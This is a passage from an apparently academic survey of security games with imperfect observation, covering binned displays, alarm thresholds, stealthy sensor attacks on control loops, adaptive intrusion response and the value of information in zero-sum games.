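An observer who remembers earlier displays can recover some of the information lost to binning. The display at minute 3 is consistent with any value above −0.33. An observer who remembers minute 2, and knows that the attacker moves one setting at a time, can rule out everything below 0.2. If the observer knows that q3 has risen by one setting every minute, the first three displays narrow the possible starting values from six to two, 0 and 0.2. Both inferences depend on assumptions about how the attacker moves, and would fail if it jumped across its range in one move.

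The observer learns nothing new from moving the transformer, because a step of 0.02 shifts V2 and V3 by exactly one bin and each voltage keeps its position within its bin. If the steps were 0.01, the operator could raise V1 once and see whether a reading changed bin, which would show which half of the bin the voltage had been in.

### States that look alike

In game theory, an information set is a set of states that a player cannot tell apart. A strategy can depend only on what the player observes, so it must prescribe the same action, or the same random mix of actions, for every state in the set.

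The cost of this can be large. Take the earlier display of "low", "normal" and "high", where "normal" runs from 0.95 to 1.05, and remove the flow readings. With V1 at 1.02 and demand at 1.4, eight of the attacker's eleven settings, from −1 to 0.4, produce "normal" at both nodes. The settings at the two ends call for opposite responses. The table gives the defender's reward for one minute after each possible move of V1:

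| State | Raise V1 | Leave V1 | Lower V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q3 = 0.4 | −1.63 | −0.67 | −0.35 |
| q3 = −1 | −0.42 | −1.48 | −3.18 |
| Average of the two | −1.03 | −1.08 | −1.76 |

If the two states are equally likely, the best single move is to raise V1, for an average of −1.03. An operator who could tell them apart would average −0.39. (Finer bins don't help every player in every game, however, because an opponent may respond to them.)

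An attacker who knows the bin edges can also stay within one bin. In this example, it can move among the eight settings without changing the display. Similarly, an attacker who knows an alarm's fixed threshold can keep the monitored quantity just below it.

### Three reasons for bins

Some bins come from the equipment. A camera that covers several doorways can show that someone has broken in without showing which door they used. Real defenders have to work within this limit, and attackers can exploit it.

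Other bins exist only to make the model easier to solve. In the grid game, an attacker could in principle adjust the action q3 continuously, but Backhaus and colleagues divided its range into eleven settings to reduce computation. The transformer's steps of 0.02, by contrast, come from its hardware. When a modeller bins observations to reduce computation, the real player sees more than the modelled one. The modeller can check the effect by making the bins finer and solving the game again.

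Bins can also stand for limited human attention. An exact reading may be on a screen that nobody is watching, or an operator may notice only that a number is "about normal". But what the operator misses changes from minute to minute and depends partly on where the operator chooses to look, and a fixed set of bins can't represent that choice.

### Alarms that cover several targets

A drone over a wildlife reserve may spot a pickup truck in a forbidden area without showing where the poachers are going. *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals* (Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti, 2015) studies a guard who receives this kind of alarm, which reveals that an attack has begun but narrows its location only to a set of targets.

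The site is a network of places joined by corridors, and the guard can walk along one corridor per turn. Each target t has a value π(t) of at most 1 and a deadline d(t), the number of turns an attack there takes. The attacker knows the guard's strategy, can see where the guard is, and chooses when and where to strike. If the guard reaches the target by the deadline, the defender gets 1 and the attacker gets 0. Otherwise the attacker gets π(t) and the defender gets 1 − π(t). The payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game.

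The alarm system has a list of signals and a probability p(s | t) that an attack on target t sets off signal s. In the main version, every attack sets off a signal and there are no false alarms, so the only uncertainty is which target is under attack.

After a signal, the guard picks a route that reaches some of the possible targets in time. The attacker's expected payoff from target t is

π(t) × Σ_s p(s | t) × Pr(the route chosen after s misses t).

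The defender minimizes the attacker's best payoff by choosing a probability for each route after each signal. These probabilities can depend on the signal but not on the target, because attacks on different targets can set off the same signal.

A small example shows what the alarm's precision is worth. A guard waits at a hub one step from each of four targets. Each target is worth 0.5 and an attack takes three turns, so the guard has time to visit two targets. The first two alarm systems below follow examples in the paper:

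| Alarm system | Attacker's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| The same signal for every target | 0.25 |
| Each target sets off its own signal with probability 0.6 and each of four other signals with probability 0.1 | 0.125 |
| A different signal for each target | 0 |

With one shared signal, the guard visits two targets at random and misses the attack half the time. In the second system, the guard goes first to the target that matches the signal and then to another at random, and misses a quarter of attacks. (There are five signals, and one matches no target. After that one, the guard again visits two at random.)

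#### Where the guard should wait

Basilico and colleagues prove that, if the alarm never misses an attack and never sounds falsely, the guard should wait at the best position and respond when the alarm sounds, rather than patrol. The argument assumes that the attacker can follow the guard's movements. Such an attacker would wait to strike until a patrol reached its least favourable point, so leaving the best position would only help the attacker.

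Waiting can still be optimal if the alarm misses some attacks. In the paper's example, it remains optimal even when half of all attacks go undetected, because one position protects every target and the next best is much worse. But Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti (2016), in *A Security Game Combining Patrolling and Alarm–Triggered Responses*, show that with missed attacks the best waiting strategy can be arbitrarily worse than the best patrol. They also find that a patrol whose next step depends only on the guard's current position can be arbitrarily worse than one that also depends on earlier positions. *Multi–resource defensive strategies for patrolling games with alarm systems* (2016), by the same three authors, notes that ignoring the alarms can also lead to arbitrarily bad strategies.

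#### How hard the response is to compute

If an error-free alarm identifies the exact target, the guard runs there. A coarse alarm leaves several possible targets, so the guard faces a routing problem with deadlines. Even with a single signal, deciding whether the guard can reach every possible target in time is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. On an arbitrary network, finding the best random mix of routes is APX-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum unless P = NP.

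The shape of the site matters a great deal:

| Shape of the site | Finding the best response |
|---|---|
| Line or closed loop | polynomial time |
| Tree with a fixed number of end points | polynomial time |
| Star, with every target joined directly to the centre | polynomial time for a single best route, open for a random mix |
| Tree in general | NP-hard |
| Arbitrary network | APX-hard |

The problem is easy on lines and loops because a route's farthest target on each side determines which targets it covers, so there are few routes to compare. The 2017 journal version of *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals* keeps the hardness results for trees and arbitrary networks and describes the error-free model as a base for versions with several guards or missed attacks.

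The running time of the main exact algorithm grows roughly as 2 to the power of the number of targets consistent with a single signal. Adding locations that are not targets increases it much less. A coarser alarm therefore makes the defender's best response harder to compute as well as less effective.

#### Results in simulation

Basilico and colleagues tested their algorithms on random networks designed to be difficult, using 100 for each setting. With one signal, their exact algorithm became too slow beyond about 16 targets. With two signals, its average running time rose from 18 seconds for 10 targets to 511 seconds for 15. Increasing the number of signals to five, still with 15 targets, raised the average only to 1,373 seconds. The better of two approximate algorithms always reached more than 80% of the defender's optimal payoff on networks small enough to check, although its theoretical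 guarantee is far weaker.

They also modelled the site of Expo 2015, the world's fair in Milan, with about 170 targets. They took the layout from public information, placed the cameras by hand and estimated the values and deadlines. Average deadlines ranged from 5 to 7.5 minutes, and crossing the site took about 7.5 minutes. The exact method could solve this much larger case because each signal covered only a small part of the site. The best place to wait was near the centre, and waiting there remained optimal even if the alarm missed about 30% of attacks.

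In the published response to one signal, the guard deals with targets that look alike by choosing at random among 18 routes. Each route covers six to eight targets, and together they cover 12 different targets. The published probabilities, when summed by target, show that the guard visits one target 86% of the time and another only 16%. The case shows that the method can handle a site of realistic size, but no guards tried these routes at the fair, so it is not evidence that they work in practice.

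### Grouping states and beliefs in network defence

Recent work on computer networks instead uses bins to make a defence computable. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout*, consider an operator whose machines may each be safe or compromised. The operator uses security alerts to form a belief about which are compromised, then decides which to restart. With K machines, this belief assigns a probability to each of 2^K possible states.

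The method reduces this in two steps. It first groups states, for example by recording only whether each zone of the network contains a compromised machine. Four machines in two zones then have 4 grouped states instead of 16. It then rounds each probability in the belief to a multiple of 1/ρ, where ρ is the resolution. For a single machine and ρ = 2, the probability of compromise can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Probabilities of 0.02 and 0.10 both round to 0, while 0.47 rounds to 0.5.

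Finer rounding quickly requires much more computation, because n states have C(n + ρ − 1, ρ) rounded beliefs, where C is the binomial coefficient. Eight machines have 256 states, which gives 32,896 rounded beliefs at ρ = 2 and about 2.8 million at ρ = 3.

Hammar and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error. Let J*(b) be the lowest expected long-run cost that the operator can achieve from belief b, and J̃(b) the estimate from the grouped model. Then

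|J̃(b) − J*(b)| ≤ ε / (1 − α),

where ε is the largest difference in J* between two beliefs in the same group, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on each future step's cost relative to the step before. Grouping two beliefs does little harm if the operator can expect almost the same cost from both. The bound can be loose, since α = 0.95 multiplies ε by 20. If the method leaves the states ungrouped and only rounds the beliefs, the error vanishes as ρ grows.

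In a simulated network, the exact problem was impractical to solve for more than two machines, or for more than five with rounding alone. Grouping the machines into zones kept the computation manageable. For four machines, the cost with two zones was within 6% of the cost without zones. Groups that a neural network learned from data did about as well as zones when there were few machines, but much worse when there were more.

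#### Recovering what the rounding loses

Hammar and colleagues use the coarse model to prepare a base policy, rather than to make the final decision. During operation, the defender keeps an unrounded estimate of its belief and simulates the consequences of each action several steps ahead. It uses the coarse model only to estimate the costs beyond those steps.

They tested this with real attacks on eight machines in a laboratory network, at ρ = 2 and without grouping the states. Lower costs are better:

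| Defence | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Restart every machine at every fifth step | 168.1 |
| Base policy from rounded beliefs | 106.0 |
| Base policy with the longest simulation ahead | 20.1 |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method | 19.7 |

Looking ahead removed most of the coarse policy's cost but took about 19 seconds of computing per decision. PPO's average was slightly lower, but its results varied far more between runs.

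The authors then used a much larger simulated network, the CAGE-2 benchmark, which has more than 10^47 states. They kept only the attacker's location, its next target and the arrangement of decoys, which left 427,500 grouped states. *Feature-Based Belief Aggregation for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (2025) uses the same grouping and, in another test problem, merges the 100 squares of a grid into nine.

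The resolution for CAGE-2 was ρ = 1, so the base policy rounded its belief to the most likely grouped state and treated that state as certain. Even so, its average cost was 15.2, close to the 13.0 to 13.7 of the best existing methods, and looking ahead reduced it to 13.2. The rounding mattered more when the decoys stopped working partway through and the base policy was out of date. The base policy's cost was then 61.7, compared with 37.9 when using the longest forward simulation.

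In the same benchmark, the value of memory depended on the learning method. PPO's average cost fell from 280 when it acted on the latest observation alone to 119 when it received a belief based on the whole history. Another method, DQN, improved only from 479 to 462. Costs varied widely between runs of both methods, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

All of these tests used an attacker with a fixed strategy, and Hammar and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work. An adaptive attacker could exploit the groups. For instance, once the base policy treats a zone as compromised, the attacker can take over a second machine there without changing anything the policy responds to.

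## Measurement noise and false alarms

An observer can reduce random error by averaging repeated readings, because the error changes from one reading to the next. Looking again at the same bin may reveal nothing new, because binning hides the same part of a value every time.

Suppose the operator in the grid game reads V2 and V3 with independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.005. The operator can still estimate the attacker's setting q3 from the difference between the voltages. The error in that difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.005, or about 0.0071, and dividing by 0.03 gives a standard deviation of about 0.24 for the estimate of q3. The attacker's settings are only 0.2 apart, so for most settings the operator's best guess would be right about a third of the time. If q3 stays constant for 16 readings, averaging them divides the standard deviation by 4, to about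 0.06, and the best guess is then right about 91% of the time.

Taking 16 readings from a display with bins 0.02 wide would not help in the same way. If the voltages stay constant, all 16 readings are identical, so the last 15 rule out no additional settings.

Repeated readings of a binned display can help if the noise enters before the binning. With errors of 0.005, a V2 of 0.987 would appear in the bin below 0.98 about 8% of the time, and a V3 of 1.017 would appear in the bin above 1.02 about 27% of the time. An operator who knows the size of the noise can estimate the voltages from these frequencies, so a little noise makes the display more informative over time.

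Averaging removes only errors that vary independently. If the meter for V3 always reads 0.005 too high, the estimate of q3 is always 0.17 too high, however many readings the operator takes. Averaging also takes time, and the attacker can move in the meantime. When q3 rises by one setting a minute, an average of past readings lags behind it, and the operator gets the smallest typical error (0.19) by averaging only the last two. The strike at the end of the drift changes q3 by 2, more than eight times the error in a single reading, so the operator would see it at once, but only after the voltage had fallen.

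### Choosing an alarm threshold

An operator with noisy readings has to decide how much evidence justifies an alarm. The usual measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio, the probability of a reading if there is an attack divided by its probability if there isn't one.

Suppose an operator wants to know whether q3 is 0, its normal value, or 0.4, its value under attack, and assume that the errors follow a normal distribution. An estimate of 0.4 is 4.2 times as likely under attack as under normal operation. If the operator initially thought an attack had a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, this estimate raises the odds to 4.2 to 9, a 32% chance. A second independent estimate of 0.4 multiplies the odds by another 4.2 and raises the chance to 66%.

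The likelihood ratio rises with the estimate, so the operator can simply sound the alarm whenever the estimate exceeds a threshold. The table shows how often this goes wrong:

| Threshold for q3 | False alarms, one reading | Missed attacks, one reading | False alarms, four readings averaged | Missed attacks, four readings averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 20% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 34% | 0.5% | 20% |
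| 0.4 | 4.5% | 50% | 0.03% | 50% |

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. More readings can reduce both errors. Even a low false-alarm rate can be a burden. With one reading a minute, a 4.5% rate produces about 65 false alarms a day.

Against an attack of fixed size and known probability π, the operator minimises the expected cost by sounding the alarm when

likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed attack) × (1 − π)/π.

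A defender has reason to set a higher threshold when attacks are rare or false alarms are expensive. But an attacker who knows the threshold can choose a different attack. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019), a review, explains that a low threshold forces attackers to weaken their attacks to stay hidden, while a high one allows more damaging attacks.

To see the effect on the best threshold, suppose that a false alarm costs 1, an undetected attack costs as much as its setting of q3, and an attack is as likely as not. The operator uses one reading. One attacker always sets q3 to 0.8, and the other knows the threshold and picks the setting that does the most expected damage:

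| Threshold | Average cost, fixed attacker | Average cost, adaptive attacker | Adaptive attacker's setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.101 | 0.149 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.058 | 0.118 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.040 | 0.122 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.141 | 0.4 |

The best threshold in the table is 0.4 against the fixed attacker and 0.3 against the adaptive one. Using 0.3 instead of 0.4 against the adaptive attacker reduces the loss only slightly. The forecast error would be larger, because an operator who chose 0.4 and expected a loss of 0.040 would incur three times that.

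*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) treats this choice as a Stackelberg game. The defender commits to a threshold, which determines the false-alarm rate and the detection delay, and the attacker responds by choosing when to attack. The defender's loss is the cost of investigating false alarms plus the expected damage from undetected attacks. In a second version, the defender changes the threshold over time. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) notes that a related zero-sum game leaves out the cost of false alarms. Without that cost, the defender in the example above would always choose the lowest threshold.

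Detection depends on where the defender looks as well as how sensitive the detectors are. According to the 2019 review, if a defender investigates only alarms at high-value targets, an attacker can strike moderate-value targets without trying to hide. In *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026), the defender configures detectors along the links of a network. Each configuration has an overall false-alarm probability and, for each route an intruder might take, a probability that the intruder goes undetected.

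### Attacks that hide in the noise of a control loop

Noise also limits what an operator can notice in an automatically controlled process, such as a chemical plant. The standard detector compares each reading with the prediction of an estimator, often a Kalman filter, which uses a model of the process and past readings. The difference is the residual r. With several sensors, the detector combines the residuals into one number,

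z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r,

where Σ describes the normal size of the residuals and the correlations between them. It raises an alarm when z exceeds a threshold α. With one sensor, z is just the square of the residual measured in standard deviations, so α = 9 means an alarm at three standard deviations. Noise alone would exceed that about 0.27% of the time.

In *Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection* (2019), the operator chooses the threshold α to get a desired false-alarm rate, and α also caps the discrepancy that an attacker can create at each step without raising an alarm.

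Small discrepancies can add up, however. Consider a process in which any deviation shrinks to 0.9 of its size each step, and an estimator that corrects its estimate by half the residual. If e is the error in the estimate, then

next e = 0.9 e − 0.5 r + random disturbance.

Suppose the residual r normally has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the alarm sounds when |r| exceeds 0.03. An attacker who can replace the sensor reading, and knows what the estimator predicts, can hold r at −0.03 indefinitely. Each step adds 0.015 to the error, which settles at 0.015 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.15, five times the alarm threshold. The controller acts on this false estimate, so the real process also moves away from its target.

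The bound of 0.15 is proportional to the noise. If the normal residual were twice as large and the operator kept the threshold at three standard deviations, the attacker could cause an error of 0.30. The bound also depends on deviations in the process shrinking by themselves. If they did not, the error would grow by at least 0.015 every step, and the attacker could do unlimited damage without causing an alarm.

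Operators expect some false alarms, so they may mistake an attack for noise if it triggers alarms at the usual rate. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) computes ellipsoids that contain every state such attacks can drive the system to.

*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) gives a more general result that does not depend on simply counting alarms. It assigns each attack a number ε that measures how detectable the attack is, and proves a limit on how much an attack at that level can worsen the operator's estimate. The limit depends on the system, the noise statistics and what the attacker knows. For some systems, the paper also gives a formula for the most damaging attack. The result applies to linear processes whose behaviour does not change over time, with a controller that uses a Kalman filter and an attacker who tampers only with the commands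 sent to the equipment.

### How much an attacker gains from seeing the alerts

In these control problems, the attacker usually knows a great deal about the detector. In *Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how much this knowledge helps.

In their simulated game, an attacker infects one more machine each turn or leaves. The attacker's action triggers an alert with probability p, and an alert occurs for unrelated reasons with probability q. A turn counts as one alert even if both happen, so the alert count rises with probability

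a = p + q − pq.

The defender sees the count but not the infections, and shuts everything down when the count reaches a threshold Th. An attacker who leaves before the shutdown or at the same moment scores the number of machines infected, and the defender loses the same amount. If the shutdown comes first, both get zero.

The defender sets the threshold at

Th = ⌊⌈1/p⌉ × a⌋,

where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. The attacker's actions cause their first alert after 1/p turns on average, and the formula gives the number of alerts of all kinds that the defender should expect by then.

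Galinkin and colleagues tested 20 values of p and 20 of q, evenly spaced from 0.01 to 0.99. They ran a million trials for each of the 400 pairs with each type of attacker:

| Attacker's knowledge | Knows p and q | Sees the alert count | Mean score | Highest average for any pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | yes | yes | 9.47 | 113.09 |
| Partial | yes | no | 3.82 | 72.07 |
| Zero | no | no | 2.38 | 16.29 |

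The attacker with full knowledge leaves when the count reaches the threshold. The attacker with partial knowledge calculates in advance how many machines to infect. The attacker with zero knowledge gets ten attempts at learning when to leave. (The paper describes its score in one place as the best of the ten attempts and in another as their average.)

#### A mistake in the stopping rule

The gaps between these scores are large, but part of them comes from a mistake in the formula that the partially informed attacker uses. It tells the attacker to infect

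(1 − p)(1 − q)/p

machines. Galinkin and colleagues derive this from the negative binomial distribution, using the expected number of failures before a given number of successes. A "success" here is a turn with an alert, so the formula counts only the turns without one. The expected number of turns of both kinds before the shutdown is Th/a, or roughly 1/p.

The difference can be large. When p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, the threshold is 9. The count can't reach 9 in fewer than nine turns, so an attacker who infects nine machines and leaves is certain to escape. The formula gives 0.9, so the simulated attacker leaves after one machine. An attacker who watches the count would average 9.9 machines. Seeing the count therefore gains the attacker about 0.9 machines, although the gain would appear to be 8.9 under the simulation's rules.

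The mistake also affects the paper's conclusion about false alarms. Galinkin and colleagues find that a high q sharply reduces how long a partially informed attacker stays when p is low, and suggest that a defender could exploit this. In their formula, (1 − q) shortens the stay. But the defender's threshold rises with q to allow for the extra alerts, so an attacker who calculated correctly would have little reason to leave earlier.

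Counting every turn would still not give the best stopping rule, because an attacker who plans to stay until the average shutdown time is often too late. When p = q = 0.01, the threshold is a single alert, and the formula gives a target of about 98 infected machines. By the printed rules, that target would yield an average score of 14, while a target of 50 would yield 19.

The simulation does not seem to follow the printed rules exactly. Under those rules, the fully informed attacker's mean score could not exceed 8.75, but the paper reports 9.47. The partially informed attacker would succeed 14% of the time at p = q = 0.01, not the reported 41%. Both reported figures fit better if the simulated defender waits for one more alert than the formula specifies.

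#### A defender who never adjusts

The defender uses the same threshold against all three attackers, although a different one might work better against a less informed attacker. The threshold also does little to separate attacks from background alerts. When p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the threshold is 5, and the count reaches it after about nine turns with an attacker and ten without one. The paper assumes a shutdown with no attacker present would cause a large loss, but every simulated game includes an attacker, so the defender never incurs that loss.

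Galinkin and colleagues acknowledge that their defender is fixed and that a more flexible one could do better. The ranking of the three attackers is plausible, since the defender doesn't react to what they know. But neither player chooses a best response, so the sizes of the gaps between the attackers are not equilibrium values of information.

### Defenders and attackers who both adapt

*Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) studies a similar zero-sum game in which both players adjust their strategies. An attacker decides when to begin an intrusion into a company network and when to abandon it. The defender has seven countermeasures to use in a fixed order, from revoking user certificates to blocking all traffic from outside. The defender is rewarded for using a countermeasure against a real intrusion, and penalized for using one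 when there is no intrusion and for every step that an intrusion continues.

The defender sees only the number of alerts in each 30-second step, weighted by priority. Ordinary users cause alerts too, so the defender keeps a belief b, the probability that an intrusion is under way. The attacker sees everything the defender sees, as well as the true state and the defender's past actions.

Hammar and Stadler prove that the defender has a best response that takes the next countermeasure when b reaches a threshold. This threshold never falls as the defender uses up countermeasures, so the defender needs the strongest evidence before cutting off the network. The proof assumes that the likelihood ratio in favour of an intrusion always rises with the alert count. In their measurements, almost all of about 72 million comparisons agreed with this assumption.

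The attacker's best response also has thresholds if the defender becomes more likely to act as b rises. The attacker starts an intrusion only if the defender is unlikely to act and abandons it if the defender becomes likely to act.

A threshold on the belief differs from a fixed threshold on the alert count because the belief also depends on earlier alerts and on how the defender expects the attacker to behave. For example, 500 alerts might trigger a countermeasure on one occasion and not on another.

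#### Training and results

To estimate the noise, the researchers built a replica of a 31-device network, ran simulated users and real attack tools on it, and recorded 23,000 steps. Most alert counts were below 1,000 with or without an intrusion, but very high counts were much more common during one. The researchers then trained the two players against each other in simulation, using the threshold form to narrow the search, and tested the resulting strategies on the replica.

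The trained defender held intrusions to an average of two steps. A rule based on Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system, allowed three. A third defender, which acted on any alert, had an average close to zero, but only because it usually used up all its countermeasures before an intrusion began. Both fixed rules did worse as the attacker adapted to them, while the trained defender improved. The trained defender also blocked the most attack traffic, but it blocked slightly more legitimate traffic than the Snort rule.

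The defender's prospects are worst when its belief b is about 0.25. At 0.5 the defender would be more uncertain but also closer to acting, so the attacker prefers the lower belief. The strategies were not tested on a live company network, for safety reasons.

#### When the meaning of an alert changes

In that game, the defender knows how often users and attackers cause alerts. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Each player has a set of candidate models of the game, which may not include the true one, and assigns more probability to those that best predict what it observes. It then draws a model according to these probabilities and plans a few steps ahead as if that model were correct. If play converges, it reaches a Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which each player responds optimally to the models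 that best fit its observations, even if those models are wrong.

One of their experiments changes the alert probabilities halfway through:

| Alert | User, before | Attacker, before | Likelihood ratio, before | User, after | Attacker, after | Likelihood ratio, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Medium priority | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
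| High priority | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 2.7 |

A medium-priority alert is evidence of an attacker before the change but of an ordinary user after it, so no fixed rule for such alerts suits both periods. The learning defender was among the best at blocking attackers, along with a Snort rule that blocks traffic with medium-priority alerts. It was also among the best at letting ordinary users through, along with a Snort rule that blocks traffic with high-priority alerts.

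This test was fairly easy because the defender's two candidate models were exactly the two true ones and the attacker never changed strategy. In another experiment, the number of users determined the alert rate, and the defender's loss increased with the error in its estimate of that number. When the number of users stayed constant, the defender identified the correct one of two candidates after 18 steps. When the number changed at every step, the defender's estimate never settled.

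#### Later work

*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), Hammar's thesis, keeps the zero-sum game in which only the defender's view is incomplete. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) gives the defender a separate observation of each machine and lets it use a move to check whether a machine is compromised.

Several newer systems plan the recovery after an attack without modeling an attacker who responds to the defender. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) looks for the shortest expected route through the stages of recovery and treats the attacker as a source of random delay. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) infers the sequence of attack actions and plans against it. Both this system and *Agentic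 Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) keep a belief about the condition of each component. These methods are better suited to an attack that has ended than to one in which the intruder is still watching the response.

### Players who misjudge the error rates

An operator rarely knows a detector's error rates exactly. *Gather or Act?* (2026), a study of incident response in cyber-physical systems, tests how much this matters when training a program to decide whether to collect more evidence or act. It distorts the beliefs behind the training data by giving the evidence too much or too little weight and by shifting the starting odds. Moderate distortions did no measurable harm, but treating the most likely cause as certain made training worse.

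The uncertainty in that study concerned faults, which, unlike an opponent, do not react to the operator's beliefs. *Security Games with Decision and Observation Errors* (Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar, 2010) examines what happens when players repeatedly misread each other's actions. Neither player knows the other's payoffs. Each keeps a running count of the other's apparent actions and responds to their frequencies, a process known as fictitious play. A small reward for randomness keeps both players' choices mixed.

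A player who knows the error rates can correct the count. In the two-gate game, the attacker's equilibrium strategy is to try the main gate 25% of the time. Suppose that the defender's log records 90% of main-gate attacks correctly but also records 20% of side-gate attacks as main-gate attacks. The log then shows the main gate in

0.9 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 37.5%

of attacks. Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.9 − 0.2 recovers the true 25%. Nguyen and colleagues show that if both players make this kind of correction with accurate error rates, the equilibrium is the same as without errors.

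Now suppose the defender believes the second error rate is 10%. The corrected figure becomes (0.375 − 0.1)/0.8, or 34%, so the defender guards the main gate more often. The attacker responds by shifting toward the side gate. Play stabilizes when the attacker tries the main gate only one time in seven, because the defender's faulty correction then gives 25% again.

The defender's mistake changes how the attacker behaves but not the average loss, if the reward for randomness is negligible. The defender keeps to the equilibrium mix, so the attacker still averages 0.75. The average changes only if the attacker also misjudges the defender's frequencies. If both players make the same mistake about the error rates, it falls slightly, to 0.73. In a general-sum game, one player's mistake alone can change the payoffs.

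Nguyen and colleagues obtain similar results for decision errors, in which a player intends one action but carries out another. Players who know their own error rates can adjust for them in advance, so they reach a different equilibrium from players who don't.

The convergence proofs cover games with two actions per player and use a continuous-time approximation of the learning process, so they do not guarantee that the step-by-step version converges. The correction also needs a lot of data when the log is inaccurate. After 100 attacks, the frequency in the log above has a typical sampling error of about 0.05, which the correction increases to 0.07. If the log labelled 60% of main-gate attacks and 50% of side-gate attacks as main-gate attacks, the correction would divide by 0.1 instead of 0.7, and the typical error would be about 0.5. If the two rates were equal, the defender could not learn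 from the log which gate the attacker prefers, no matter how long they kept it.

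## When better information helps a player and when it harms

Better meters, finer displays and more reliable alarms can leave a defender worse off against an attacker, because the attacker may behave differently once it knows what the defender sees. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, where better information never hurts the player who receives it. A defender who faces only chance can also never expect to do worse with more information.

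### Ranking observations for one decision-maker

A garbling replaces an observation o with a new one, o′, chosen with a probability q(o′ | o) that depends on nothing but o. The new observation model is

O′(o′ | s) = Σ_o q(o′ | o) O(o | s).

Take the earlier alarm that sounds with probability 0.8 if an intruder is present and 0.1 if not. Suppose a faulty relay carries the signal to the control room. It passes on 5/7 of the real soundings and turns 1/7 of the silences into soundings. The operator then hears an alarm with probability

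0.8 × 5/7 + 0.2 × 1/7 = 0.6

if an intruder is present, and

0.1 × 5/7 + 0.9 × 1/7 = 0.2

if not. An operator with the original alarm could imitate the relay by drawing random numbers, and so could match any result that the relayed alarm allows. The original is therefore at least as good whatever the operator has to decide. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved the converse as well: if one observation is at least as good as another in every decision problem, the other is a garbling of it.

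Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs unranked. Consider a cautious alarm that sounds with probability 0.5 if there is an intruder and 0.01 if not. No relay can turn the original alarm into this one, or this one into the original. Which is better depends on the costs. If an intruder is present 10% of the time and a missed intruder costs 10, the average costs are:

| Cost of a false alarm | Original alarm (0.8 and 0.1) | Cautious alarm (0.5 and 0.01) |
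|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

### Zero-sum games

In a game, the comparison has to cover what both players see. An information structure is the joint probability distribution of the state and the two players' observations. Pęski (2008), in *Comparison of information structures in zero-sum games*, found the exact condition for one structure to be at least as good for a player as another in every zero-sum game. Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2021), in *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures*, write it as follows. Player 1 does at least as well under u as under v in every zero-sum game if and only if there are garblings q1 and q2 with

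q1.u = v.q2,

where q1.u is u with player 1's observation garbled, and v.q2 is v with player 2's observation garbled.

If the structures differ only in that player 1's observation in v is a garbling of its observation in u, the condition holds with player 2's observation unchanged, so better information never hurts the player who receives it. The condition also implies that a player is never hurt when its opponent's information gets worse, so an attacker who sees everything is the worst case for the defender. Pęski's proof covered finite sets of states and observations. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel later extended the result to continuous states and observations, such as exact voltages, as they recount in *Continuity Properties of Value Functions in Information Structures* (2021).

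*Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* shows that in zero-sum games, each player always gains from knowing more, and the value is always concave in a certain space of probabilities. Conversely, any function with both properties is the value function of some zero-sum game, so there is little more to say about zero-sum games in general.

The theorem does not guarantee a gain when both players receive the same information. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study an AI adviser that cannot tell defenders from attackers. In one of their games, a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and each player searches one place. If only one player finds the treasure, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both or neither find it, each gets 1/2.

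| Who knows where the treasure is | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/2 |
| The defender | 3/4 |
| Both players | 1/2 |

The informed defender always searches the right place, and an uninformed attacker goes there half the time. In this game, advice does not help the defender if the attacker can also read it. In another game, the defender gains if the adviser tells both players part of the truth, but not if it tells them everything.

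### Why "just ignore it" is not a proof

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games Involving Teams Against Teams*, warn that being able to ignore an extra reading does not prove it harmless in games, even zero-sum ones. The argument works against an opponent whose strategy is fixed. But an opponent who knows about the reading will expect the player to use it and may change strategy in advance. Ignoring the reading then does not restore the player's old payoff.

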